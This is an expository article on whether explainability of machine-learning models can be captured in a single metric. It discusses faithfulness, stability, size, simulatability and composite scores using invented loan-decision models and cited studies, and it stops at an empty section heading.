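# Measuring explainability with a single number: model complexity, cognitive functional complexity and why no unified metric exists

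## What would a single metric of explainability measure?

Explainability is the degree to which a given audience can understand how an AI model reaches its outputs, either from the model itself or from explanations of it. A metric is any rule that assigns a number to a model or an explanation, and researchers have proposed many for explainability. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use such metrics, but no consensus on which are appropriate.

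People can need different things from an explanation of the same system. *Trustworthy AI*, a survey by Li, Qi and colleagues (2021), gives two examples from lending. An applicant wants to know why the bank declined her and what she could change. In the United States, Regulation B requires a creditor who denies an application to disclose the principal reasons and accurately describe the factors it considered or scored, as Broniatowski (2021) points out in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. A bank executive, on the other hand, wants to understand the system in order to catch its defects.

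### Three loan models

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into an output. A developer first picks a family of functions with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training algorithm then sets those numbers so that the outputs fit past cases. Broniatowski writes the family as f(a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ), which training turns into one particular function, such as f(5x₁ + … + 9xₙ), that returns a prediction for each new case. Complexity can mean something different before and after training. Expressive capacity is the complexity of the most complex function that the family can represent, and effective complexity is the complexity of the function that one trained model computes.

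Three invented models for deciding on loans will make the later arguments easier to check.

Model A is a decision tree. It approves an application if income is at least $30,000 and debt is below $10,000, and otherwise declines it.

Model B is a linear score over five features: income, debt, number of late payments, average age of the applicant's accounts, and number of accounts in good standing. It computes s = w₁x₁ + … + w₅x₅ + b and approves when s is zero or more, so training sets five weights and one constant. Real lenders use models much like this. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that the credit-scoring company FICO trains logistic regressions, which convert linear scores to probabilities, and gives interpretability as a reason.

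Model C is a small neural network with the same five inputs, eight hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit computes its own weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The output is a weighted sum of the eight results plus a constant. The hidden layer has 5 × 8 weights and 8 constants, and the output has 8 weights and 1 constant, for a total of 57 parameters.

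A loan officer can read Model A in seconds. She can tell from Model B how much an extra thousand dollars of debt lowers the score. Model C would fit on an index card, but she could explain almost none of its numbers to an applicant. Debt feeds into all eight hidden units, and its effect on the output depends on the other four inputs.

### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

Models A and B belong to a group that Li and colleagues describe as explainable by design, along with rule-based learners and several older statistical methods. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term glass-box for models whose decision logic is explicit and whose complexity stays at a human scale. Model C needs a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after training for a model that people cannot read directly. A common method is to run the network on many applications that differ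 slightly from the declined one and fit a small linear model to the results. The linear model might show that debt mattered most for applicants like this one. This explanation is an approximation and can be wrong, so researchers also ask about its faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what the network does. Many modern models, including large language models, have no known readable design, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for them.

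A model's type alone does not determine whether it is explainable. Lipton argued that a deep enough tree, an unwieldy rule list or a linear model with very many inputs could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021), in *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*, give the example of a regression with 1,000 inputs and hundreds of interaction terms, which many people would call unintelligible even though regression is a textbook example of an explainable method. A complexity count looks promising as a metric because size matters too.

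### Explainability and interpretability

Researchers disagree about how interpretability relates to explainability. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) identifies three positions. Some researchers treat interpretability as a prerequisite for explainability and hold that if people can see how a model works, its outputs are explainable by default. Others hold that every explainable model is interpretable but that some interpretable models yield no valid explanation. Still others use the words interchangeably. Practitioners are similarly divided. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 participants from industry and academia accepted the words as interchangeable, while 10 took interpretability to mean understanding the model and its inner workings.

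Writers who distinguish explanation from interpretation do so in different ways. For Broniatowski, an explanation describes the mechanism behind an output and an interpretation gives its meaning to the user. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls models "interpretable" if their form is constrained so that they are useful to someone or obey the known structure of a domain. She uses "explaining" to mean using a second model to account for a black box. Model C with a linear approximation attached would be explained but not interpretable in Rudin's sense. A metric of "interpretability" could therefore score either a model's form or what its output means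 to a user, so writers need to define the word each time they use it.

### The claim that a unified metric is central

Li and colleagues reviewed how people evaluate each requirement for trustworthy AI. They could cite a core metric for robustness against attack, the smallest change to an input that makes the model go wrong, but none for explainability. They attributed this largely to the ambiguity of explainability as a psychological notion. Many studies instead use interviews, questionnaires or tests of how well a person and an AI system perform together, they observed, and direct quantitative measurement "remains a problem". Earlier work had used tree depth and the size of a rule set as surrogates for explainability, but Li and colleagues called these measurements of model complexity "naive".

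Li and colleagues believe that a unified quantitative metric "lies at the very heart of fundamental AI research" and that two lines of work may inspire one. They cite *Model complexity of deep learning*, a 2021 survey by Hu and colleagues, for the first and *Measurement of the cognitive functional complexity of software*, a 2003 conference paper by Wang and Shao, for the second. Wang and Shao proposed multiplying a program's inputs and outputs by weights for how hard its control structures are to understand.

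Li and colleagues offer this only as a belief, in two sentences, and don't argue why either line of work should succeed. Their wording also suggests that someone had recently measured the cognitive functional complexity of machine-learning models, but the paper they cite is about ordinary software and is eighteen years older than the survey. They attribute the difficulty to psychology, yet both of their suggestions start from properties of the artefact. The software measure does at least include weights meant to reflect human effort.

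### What the number could be attached to

A unified metric would be a single number for comparing explainability across different kinds of models and explanations, and across audiences and tasks. Its designer has to decide whether the number describes the model, an explanation of the model, or a person's understanding.

Measures of the model itself are easy to compute and don't depend on who is reading it. Rudin considers sparsity, meaning the use of few features, a helpful measure for structured data, because people can handle only about seven, plus or minus two, cognitive entities at once. Psychologists call such an entity a cognitive chunk, a piece of information that a person holds in working memory as one item. But one still has to choose what to count. Models B and C are equal by number of inputs, since both use five, but B has 6 parameters and C has 57.

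Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish the thing to be explained, the process of explaining it and the resulting information. Most metrics assess the process by its output. Such a metric might measure how short or how faithful an explanation is, but these two qualities can conflict. A printout of all 57 parameters is a perfectly faithful account of Model C but doesn't help an applicant, while "Your debt was too high" is easy to follow but may be false. Dembinsky and colleagues also point out that when an explanation seems odd, a viewer cannot tell from looking at it whether the model is flawed or the explaining method has failed.

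The same model can be easier for one person to understand than for another. Merry and colleagues define explainability relative to a model's purpose, its audience and the language of the explanation. Their example is EuroSCORE II, a medical risk model of a type that usually has few factors and few interactions. Trained clinicians can interpret it, but many patients would need their doctor's help. The formula is the same for both groups, so no count taken from it could reflect this difference. Moshkovitz and colleagues also do not treat explainability as a property of the model alone, and Rudin thinks interpretability depends too much on the domain to have an all-purpose definition. Zhong defines both explainability and interpretability, but warns that the definitions are relative to an observer and are not measurement scales.

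Researchers can still measure explainability by fixing an audience and a task and recording how well people do. Each result is a value for that combination, and the hard part of a *unified* metric is making such values comparable. If explainability is about what an audience can understand, numbers attached to models and explanations are easily counted proxies for it.

### Three levels of evaluation

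*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) is mainly about how far to trust a proxy. It defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand, which is close to explainability as defined above. It also distinguishes three levels at which researchers can evaluate interpretability, a scheme that much of the field has adopted.

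Application-grounded evaluation measures how well real users do the real task. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with the system's help, or loan officers might look for applications that Model C wrongly declined. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the results compared with a demanding baseline: how much an explanation written by another human would have helped. Such studies are expensive and take up experts' time, but they test the system on the task it is meant for.

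Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks, and the participants can be lay people. A researcher might show them two explanations and ask which is better, or give them an explanation and an input and ask what the model will output. She might give them the output as well and ask what would have to change to get a different one, which is what the declined applicant in the loan example wants to know.

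Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher chooses a formal proxy for explanation quality, such as tree depth, rule-set size or another raw complexity count, and scores or optimises that. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this approach most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of model, but they also allow it when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical. They leave open which proxies suit which applications, and ask how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes (stored example cases), since one prototype can hold far more information than one feature.

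Doshi-Velez and Kim also sketched a way to find out, using a table with a row for every real task and a column for every method. Each cell would record how well the method served people on that task. One cell might hold the performance of doctors who used a tree of depth less than 4 to identify pneumonia among patients under 30. Statistical techniques could then extract the few underlying factors that account for the pattern. One number per method could summarise the table if the methods ranked in roughly the same order on every task, but not if the order changed from task to task. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that filling the table would be expensive, since each cell requires an experiment in a real application.

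### Simulatability

Researchers now usually measure understanding of a model by simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output for a new input, given the model or an explanation of it.

Lipton used the word more strictly, calling a model simulatable if a person can contemplate the whole of it at once, or can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton saw that a model might meet one of these conditions but not the other. A full binary tree of depth 10 has 2,047 nodes, too many to hold in mind, but any one decision takes only ten questions. A patient person with a calculator can work through Model C's 48 multiplications and eight applications of the nonlinear function, but she might still have no better idea why the model produced that output.

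Later researchers turned the idea into a test score. In *ConSim* (2025), a participant first reads a description of the task and a general explanation of the model, then studies sample cases with the model's outputs, and finally predicts the outputs for new cases with no explanation in view. The score is the fraction of predictions that match the model's outputs, so a participant who correctly predicts one of the model's mistakes gets credit for it.

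Such a score means little without a baseline. Suppose Model C approves 80 of 100 test applications. Someone who answers "approve" every time scores 0.80 without understanding the model. If readers of an explanation score 0.85, their gain over that baseline is 0.05.

The problem becomes especially serious when researchers replace human participants with language models to save money. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, ran such tests on text classifiers, using equal numbers of cases that the classifier had got right and wrong. A simulator that always gave the true answer would therefore score 0.5. Given only the task description and the class names, with no examples or explanations, the language models still scored above 0.7 on several datasets, which required matching at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Adding explanations produced small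 but statistically significant gains. Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators mostly solved the classification task themselves, but they do not say that the explanations went unused.

Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" created another shortcut. A dummy explanation that only revealed which class each label stood for outscored every other concept-based method in the test, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues now recommend including such a dummy as a baseline in all these tests, and drawing a larger share of the test cases from the classifier's mistakes, where knowing the right answer does not help.

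## How is explainability measured now, and can the measures be combined?

Most metrics belong to one of five families. Researchers check whether an explanation is faithful to the model, check whether it stays stable when the input barely changes, measure its size, ask people to rate it, or record how well people do a task. The first three can be computed without participants.

Reviewers have classified explainability metrics in several ways. Dembinsky and colleagues excluded metrics that need participants and sorted the rest into 41 groups and seven desirable qualities: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. An earlier review by Nauta and colleagues, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2023), used twelve properties: correctness, output-completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity, covariate complexity, compactness,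 composition, confidence, context, coherence and controllability. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), Subhash, Chen and colleagues compared the mathematical definitions behind such names and reduced the twelve to four: faithfulness, robustness, compactness and homogeneity (whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people). They also found that papers sometimes used "robustness", "stability" and even "fidelity" for the same property.

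### Faithfulness

A faithfulness test checks whether the features that an explanation ranks as important affect the model's output. In a deletion test, the researcher replaces the top-ranked feature's value with a neutral one, such as the average over all applicants, and records the model's new output. She then moves down the ranking, replacing one more feature each time, until she has replaced them all. If the ranking is right, the output should drop early. The area under the resulting curve, or deletion AUC, summarizes the test as one number.

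Suppose Model C, the small neural network from the loan example, gives an applicant a score of 0.90, and an explanation ranks debt first and income second. Replacing the five features one by one in the explanation's order lowers the score to 0.50, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20. The area under the curve of these scores, with the horizontal axis scaled from 0 to 1, is 0.36. An explanation with the opposite ranking might produce 0.88, 0.85, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.20, for an area of 0.73. The first explanation is better on this test because the score falls sooner, which gives a smaller area.

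*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) describes several ways deletion AUC can mislead. The result depends heavily on the choice of neutral value. If the researcher sets account age to zero for someone with a long record of late payments, the input resembles nobody in the training data, and the network may be reacting to that oddity. An explanation method could even score well by picking features whose removal produces such inputs. Correlated features cause the opposite error. If late payments and accounts in good standing carry much the same information, deleting one changes the output little because the network still has the other, so a good explanation gets a bad score.

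Model A, the two-question decision tree, needs no such test because the tree is its own explanation and is therefore faithful by construction. A unified metric would have to compare Model A's automatic perfect score with Model C's measured score, which is rather unreliable.

### Stability and size

People tend to assume that an explanation for one case also holds for very similar cases. A common measure of stability, maximum sensitivity, is the largest change in the explanation that a small change in the input can cause:

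max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖, over all inputs x′ within a distance r of x

Here E(x) is the list of importance scores that the explanation gives for input x. Suppose one applicant's explanation gives debt 0.6 and income 0.3, and a second applicant with $50 more debt gets 0.2 and 0.7. The scores differ by 0.4 each, so the distance between the explanations is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57. Researchers usually estimate the maximum by sampling nearby inputs.

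A low value isn't always good, since a method that gave every applicant the same explanation would score a perfect zero. A high value may also reflect the model itself. Subhash and colleagues note that the stability of an explanation depends partly on how sharply the model's function curves. The measure doesn't apply to an explanation of the whole model, which is the same for every input.

The simplest measure of size counts the features whose importance exceeds some small threshold. If only debt, income and late payments score above the threshold, the explanation has size 3. Other formulas use the entropy of the scores or count cognitive chunks. Subhash and colleagues define compactness as the cognitive effort needed to understand an explanation, but they observe that the formulas in the literature all measure some form of size.

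Researchers also measure different things for different kinds of explanation. According to a 2021 survey by Zhou and colleagues that Gipiškis and Kurasova cite, metrics for explanations that use simpler models or examples mostly measure simplicity, while metrics for lists of important features mostly measure soundness. A rule list and a feature ranking may therefore have no score in common.

### Ratings and task performance

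To collect ratings, a researcher shows people an explanation, asks them how much they agree with statements such as "I understand why the system declined this application", and averages their answers. Ratings capture how people respond to an explanation, which no count of features can, but people are poor judges of whether an explanation is true. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining it closely. They also cite studies in which ratings of the same explanation varied with the task and the rater's cultural background.

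Task performance is harder to win by sounding convincing. The researcher randomly assigns people to groups, gives only some groups the explanation, and sets everyone the same test. The measure is the difference in average score:

gain = mean score with the explanation − mean score without it

The test might be a simulatability task, a quiz about the system, or a real decision. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that studies with people should measure performance on such tests instead of whether users find an explanation plausible or satisfying. Each gain still applies only to the audience and task tested.

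### What researchers and practitioners do

Moshkovitz and colleagues collected 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They give the period as 2023–2024, although their breakdown includes ICLR 2025. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what they were trying to achieve, and 11% reported a user study. New metrics were more common than user studies, at 17%.

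These percentages are based on what papers claim, so the 56% includes any faithfulness test, regardless of quality. The researchers checked 25 of the model's roughly 12,000 answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. That is reassuring for a figure like 77%, but an error rate of about one in eight could considerably distort a figure of 11%. The sample also omits conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. When Moshkovitz and colleagues ran the same questions on 2025 papers from a computer vision conference and a language-processing conference, about 19% and 20% reported user studies. Formal definitions were even rarer there, at 0% and 4%.

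They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanations in a recent project. Respondents could choose several answers to each question.

| How respondents checked that explanations were correct | Share |
|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 38.2% |
| Used a quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
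| Did not check, but the explanations matched expectations | 14.7% |
| Did not check and were not sure | 8.8% |

When asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality, yet about three quarters said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. The reported benefit is hard to interpret when so many people did not know how to judge the explanations.

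The survey was small, so the 35.3% who used a metric were only 12 people, and the 44.1% who didn't know how to check quality were 15. About 71% of respondents worked in academia and 18% in industry, so the results are weak evidence about banks or hospitals. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond. They also conclude that practitioners ignore metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter to their work. That is plausible, but the questionnaire had no question about why people avoided metrics.

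### How far the metrics agree

If different metrics ranked explanation methods in the same order, the choice between them would hardly matter. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, tested this on models that process documents such as forms and receipts. They applied 13 explanation methods to four models and eight datasets and scored the results with 17 metrics. They then compared the metrics' rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed ones. For n methods without ties, the formula is

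ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a method's two ranks. If two metrics rank four methods identically except for swapping the top two, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8.

Five of the faithfulness metrics correlated strongly with one another, and a sixth correlated moderately with them (around 0.5 to 0.65). Two others, infidelity and monotonicity, did not correlate with any of the rest, and Saifullah and colleagues judged them unreliable in this setting. Infidelity gave nearly every method the same score. Monotonicity can only be 0 or 1, and it was usually 0 because a little noise was enough to make a method fail the test.

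The high correlations among the five metrics are encouraging, but they cannot establish construct validity, meaning that the metrics measure the property they are named after. All five replace features with neutral values, and the researchers used the same neutral values throughout, so a poor choice would push all five scores in the same direction.

Three of the four complexity metrics correlated moderately with one another (about 0.54 to 0.66), but the fourth, effective complexity, had almost no relationship to them. Saifullah and colleagues attribute this to the fact that effective complexity depends on how the model responds to altered inputs, while the other three depend only on the explanation. This metric scores explanations and is unrelated to the effective complexity of a trained model defined earlier.

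The study did not report correlations between the faithfulness and complexity families, but its rankings show that the two can differ widely. The attention rollout method ranked first for stability but was one of the two worst on the individual complexity metrics. Integrated gradients was among the four most faithful methods, but it tended to spread importance across the whole document, which made its explanations hard to read. Many other differences between methods were not statistically significant, so even on a single metric, methods with different scores may be effectively tied.

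Occlusion, raw attention and integrated gradients all scored well overall, but high-scoring methods could still disagree about what a model relied on. For one model that sorts scanned documents, raw attention attributed up to 80% of the most important features to the page image, while integrated gradients pointed mainly to the text.

Part of the trouble is poor reporting. From eleven surveys published between 2021 and 2025, Gipiškis and Kurasova identify five recurring problems:

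- Researchers introduce metrics without stating which property they target.
- They report results without the context in which those results hold.
- Few test how sensitive a new metric is to its own settings.
- Few acknowledge or interpret disagreements between metrics.
- Many metrics have no available implementation.

Gipiškis and Kurasova propose that every new metric come with a standard card that records its assumptions, its known failures and how someone could game it. The card would make disagreements easier to trace, but they accept that it would not settle which properties an explanation should have.

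### How weights decide the ranking

The obvious way to get a single number is to score each property from 0 to 1 and take a weighted average. Suppose explanation P scores 0.9 on faithfulness and 0.3 on simplicity, and explanation Q scores 0.6 and 0.7.

| Weights (faithfulness, simplicity) | P | Q | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Q |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.63 | P |

The order changes when the weight on faithfulness passes 4/7, or about 0.57. The correct weight depends on who will use the explanation, not on anything about P or Q, so two users can be right to choose different weights. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant with a scientist studying a model that predicts how proteins interact. The applicant needs a short list with no false entries, because she may act on any of them. The scientist can weed out false leads and will spend time on a long explanation,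 but she doesn't want it to omit anything.

The choice of units can also introduce weights unnoticed. In 2021 Avi Rosenfeld proposed four measures for explanations made of rules. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2023) lists them as performance difference, number of rules, number of features and stability. Performance difference is the gap between the model's performance and that of the explanation's rules on their own. It would be zero for Model A, because the model itself consists of those rules.

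These four numbers have different units, so adding them requires a conversion. For example, one explanation might have a performance difference of 0.05 and 20 rules, and another a difference of 0.15 and 5 rules. Lower is better for both measures. If an analyst divides the number of rules by 100 and adds the two measures, the totals are 0.25 and 0.20, so the second explanation scores better. If she divides by 1,000, the totals are 0.07 and 0.155, so the first scores better. The choice of divisor has the same effect as a weight. Keeping the four measures separate avoids this problem but gives no single score.

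### Multiplying the parts

Porcedda (2023), in *Interpretability Is Not Explainability*, multiplies instead of adding:

explainability = interpretability × completeness × understandability

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. Interpretability in this formula means how well one can state a relation between the system's inputs and outputs. Completeness is how closely the explanation follows that relation, and understandability is how well a user could reproduce the system's behaviour from the explanation. Multiplying the factors has a clear advantage over averaging them, because one very low factor makes the whole score low. The printout of Model C's 57 parameters would therefore score badly.

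Understandability depends on the explanation's complexity, ω, and on the complexity that the user can tolerate, ω_b. Porcedda offers two formulas, one of which is

U = exp(−(ω / 3ω_b)²)

This gives about 0.9 when the complexity exactly matches the user's tolerance. For a rule with n conditions on s different features, the complexity is

ω = (n / s)(n − 1)

Model A's approval rule has two conditions on two features, so its complexity is 1. A rule with four conditions on four features has complexity 3. Using the same feature twice makes a rule more complex. This seems reasonable, but Porcedda did not test the formula against human effort.

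Porcedda applied the score to a system that recommends educational resources and to a classifier for iris flowers. The classifier was a support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary, and the explanations were rules extracted from it. Porcedda set interpretability to 1 on the grounds that the model is fully open to inspection, and completeness to 1 on the grounds that the rules describe it completely. The claim about completeness is doubtful, since the extraction method only approximates the boundary. The reasoning about interpretability would also give Model C a 1 for interpretability as soon as its owner published the 57 parameters.

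For the recommender, the average rule complexity was 4.06. Porcedda also added feature-importance explanations, scored separately at 0.81, and combined the two scores by the rule

total = larger + (1 − larger) × smaller

With these figures and the same two factors set to 1, a user tolerance of 4.06 would give a total of about 0.98, and a tolerance of 1 would give about 0.84. The formula accounts for the audience through this tolerance, but Porcedda did not estimate it for anyone and reported only that the total lies between 0.81 and 1.

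The rule for combining explanations also means that adding another can never lower the total. Ten explanations that score only 0.3 each would together score 0.97, even if no one would read all ten. Porcedda mentions limits on the number of explanations as future work.

### Counting the questions that a text answers

Sovrano and Vitali derive their measure from the philosopher Peter Achinstein's theory of explanation instead of a list of properties. Achinstein held that to explain something is to answer a question with the intention of producing understanding. Their score, Degree of Explainability (DoX), rises with the number of basic questions, such as why, how, what and when, that a text answers about the things that need explaining.

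To compute DoX, an analyst first lists the aspects to explain, such as "debt" and "income". Software splits the text into small units, roughly one clause each. For every basic question about every aspect, a language model then estimates how pertinent each unit is as an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The software discards near-duplicates and units below a threshold and adds up the rest. The average DoX is the mean of these sums:

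average DoX = (1 / (|Q| × |A|)) Σ P(q, a)

Here Q is the set of basic questions, A is the set of aspects, and P(q, a) is the total pertinence of the text to question q about aspect a.

For example, the sentence "Your debt was too high" could be scored on two aspects, debt and income, and two questions, why and how. If its pertinence is 0.6 to "why debt?" and 0.4 to "how debt?", and it contains nothing about income, the four sums are 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, so the average DoX is 0.25. Adding a different sentence about debt with the same pertinence would double the average. The score has no upper limit and tends to be higher for longer texts.

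Sovrano and Vitali call it naive to weight all questions and aspects equally. They note that researchers seem to regard "why" as the most important question, but they consider any particular choice of weights somewhat subjective and treat the plain average as the objective alternative. Equal weighting is also a choice of weights, though, and an applicant who wants to know why the bank declined her gains little from a text that scores well on "who" and "when".

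In their first test, Sovrano and Vitali computed the average DoX of a credit approval system and a heart disease predictor, with and without their built-in explanations. They repeated this with two language models.

| System | Language model | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | MiniLM | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Credit approval | Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.19 | 0.63 |
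| Heart disease | MiniLM | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Heart disease | Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.24 | 0.61 |

The score rose in every case, but this is an easy test, as Sovrano and Vitali point out, because removing the explanation removes text about the aspects they were scoring. The absolute values also depend on the software. In the preprint, Sovrano and Vitali (2021) used an earlier release with MiniLM and reported 0.46 and 1.52 for the same credit system. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same language model and software release.

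The second test drew on two user studies. In the first, 103 people recruited online took a seven-question quiz about the credit system. About half saw only the system's standard explanation, while the others could also look up terms in material drawn from 58 web pages. The extra material raised the average DoX from 1.19 to 18.75, according to the preprint. On the five questions the standard explanation could not answer, the group with the extra material did significantly better (p = 0.007). In the second study, 89 students used one of four versions of the heart disease system. Users of all three versions with extra web pages did better than users of the standard one on the questions it could not answer, and the average DoX rose from 0.21 to 21.59.

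Sovrano and Vitali's results do not fully support their conclusion that DoX can serve as a cheaper and fully objective stand-in for user studies. The comparison covered only questions whose answers were missing from the standard explanation, so it mainly shows that people answer more questions correctly when they have a text that contains the answers. Several of the questions, such as "What is LDL?", were about medicine rather than how the model reached its prediction. Each study also compared only two levels of DoX, which were very far apart. Nobody tested the kind of comparison a metric is for, such as whether a text that scores 0.8 is easier to understand than one that scores 0.6.

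The three extended versions of the heart disease system used the same material, so they had the same DoX, although one was a document of more than 50 pages and another let users type in questions. Sovrano and Vitali accept that systems with the same DoX can differ in how well they help people, because DoX measures the information and not its presentation.

DoX also doesn't measure whether an explanation is true. "Your debt was too high" gets the same score whether or not debt affected the decision. Sovrano and Vitali therefore recommend always using DoX together with a metric of correctness. An analyst who does this has two numbers again, and to rank explanations she must decide how much weight to give each.

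## Why has no single metric been agreed?

Researchers give five main reasons. There is no agreed definition of explanation, different audiences need different things, faithful explanations tend to be complicated, there is usually no true explanation to check against, and nobody knows how to weigh one quality against another. Some of these reasons would rule out certain kinds of unified metric, while others only make one hard to build.

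### The missing definition

Lipton argued that "interpretability" names several distinct ideas, so it would be unclear what a single measure of it was measuring. One of these ideas is simulatability. Another is *decomposability*, which means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A third is *algorithmic transparency*, which means that people understand how training produces the model, for example because they can prove that training will settle on a unique solution. Lipton also included post-hoc explanations, which can be informative without revealing how the model works.

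These ideas can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Linear models do better on algorithmic transparency, but to match a neural network's accuracy they often need heavily processed inputs, which are harder to interpret than the raw inputs the network can use. Even a weight that is easy to read can be misleading, because it can change with the model's other inputs. In Lipton's example of a flu risk model, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

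Lipton also suggested why interpretability is so hard to define. Metrics like accuracy need only predictions and correct answers, so people who also ask for interpretability must want something these metrics don't measure, perhaps fairness, evidence about causes, or confidence that the model will work in new conditions. On this view, the word partly stands for goals that nobody has managed to write as a formula.

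According to Moshkovitz and colleagues, explanations that list important features have no agreed formal definition, and even faithfulness has several incompatible tests, so a method can pass one and fail another. One test randomises the model's parameters, another alters the inputs, and a third retrains the model.

Precise definitions are possible, though. A counterfactual explanation, for instance, gives the smallest change to the input that would alter the output. Researchers could therefore overcome the lack of a general definition by agreeing on one. Lipton's point would still hold, because a metric for one chosen property would not measure the others.

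### Does complexity make a model less explainable?

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) applied four definitions of explanation from the philosophy of science to neural networks. They concluded that adding complexity to an explanation of something does not make that thing any less explainable, which they call the "indefeasibility thesis". If true, this would undercut complexity as a measure of explainability.

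On the deductive-nomological account, explaining an event means deducing it from particular facts and at least one law. For example, a steel bearing moves across a table because magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet near. A physicist could add the friction of the table, the initial distance and more detailed laws. This would make the explanation harder to understand, but it would still be an explanation because the conclusion would still follow from the premises. Erasmus and colleagues argue similarly for accounts that rely on statistical laws, causal processes or mechanisms, since a mechanism with more parts, for example, is still a mechanism.

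Their main example is an 18-layer network that classifies mammograms by breast density. Someone who has every weight and connection, and the numbers that encode the image, can deduce which class the network will assign. By the same reasoning, a printout of Model C's structure and 57 parameters, together with the application, fully explains the bank's decision, and a network with 57 billion parameters would be just as explainable.

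Erasmus and colleagues accept that few people could follow such an explanation. They say that complexity makes explanations harder to understand, and that understanding varies from person to person. They use "interpretation" only for turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Their dispute with complexity-based metrics is therefore largely about words. Their "understandability" is explainability as defined earlier, and complexity remains a plausible proxy for it. Under their own definition of "explainable", every neural network is explainable, so a metric would have little to measure.

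Complexity counts are also somewhat useful because human cognition is limited. Lipton conceded that a "reasonable" time for working through a model is subjective, but he thought these limits might confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude. A count could then separate Model A from a network with billions of parameters for any reader, but it would be less reliable for two models of similar size.

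Other philosophers dispute the thesis itself. Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, points to a fifth account, in which a good explanation derives many kinds of phenomena from a few tightly specified patterns of argument. On this account, explanation comes in degrees, and complexity can reduce it. The mammogram network needs a huge number of premises to reach conclusions about one kind of image, so Prasetya considers it unexplainable in this sense. Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that an explanation that unifies less is still an explanation. But they agree with Prasetya that people should ask in what sense AI systems are explainable, instead of whether they are.

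In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez objects that a list of weights is not a law, because laws are general and the weights describe one artefact. This is a serious objection to the deductive-nomological version. He also claims that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers, because many different settings would perform equally well. That seems mistaken when the network's owner can open the file and read them. Páez would drop the word "explanation" and aim for understanding, which he judges by what people can do with their knowledge, such as working out what would have happened with a different input.

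### Different people, different scores

If a metric is meant to measure understanding, the score depends on who is trying to understand and why. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, imagine a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs. The passenger wants to know that the car hit the wall to save a life. A court wants to know which rules led to the decision and who is responsible for the damage. An explanation that serves one of them may be useless to the others.

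Gilpin and colleagues conclude that a "one size fits all" metric is inappropriate. They propose something like a nutrition label, with separate scores for interpretability, accuracy, elaborateness (how deep the explanation goes) and faithfulness. They also suggest that developers and regulators need high faithfulness, users such as doctors need medium, and the people a decision affects need only low. These levels are judgements rather than findings, and the last is doubtful. A declined applicant may spend a year paying off debt because the bank's explanation mentioned it, even if debt had little effect on the decision.

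Standards of understanding also change over time. Páez cites the philosopher Henk de Regt, who points out that in the seventeenth century a theory of mechanics seemed intelligible only if it described bodies acting on each other by contact. After Newton's success, action at a distance became the standard of intelligibility.

This reason does make one kind of unified metric impossible. Suppose statisticians correctly predict 90% of a linear model's outputs and 80% of a large decision tree's, while loan officers correctly predict 65% and 85%. A metric that gave each model one fixed score could not rank the two models correctly for both groups. A metric that took the audience and task as inputs could, and it could still report every result on one scale. A table of results like the one Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed would show how often such reversals happen.

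### Faithfulness against simplicity

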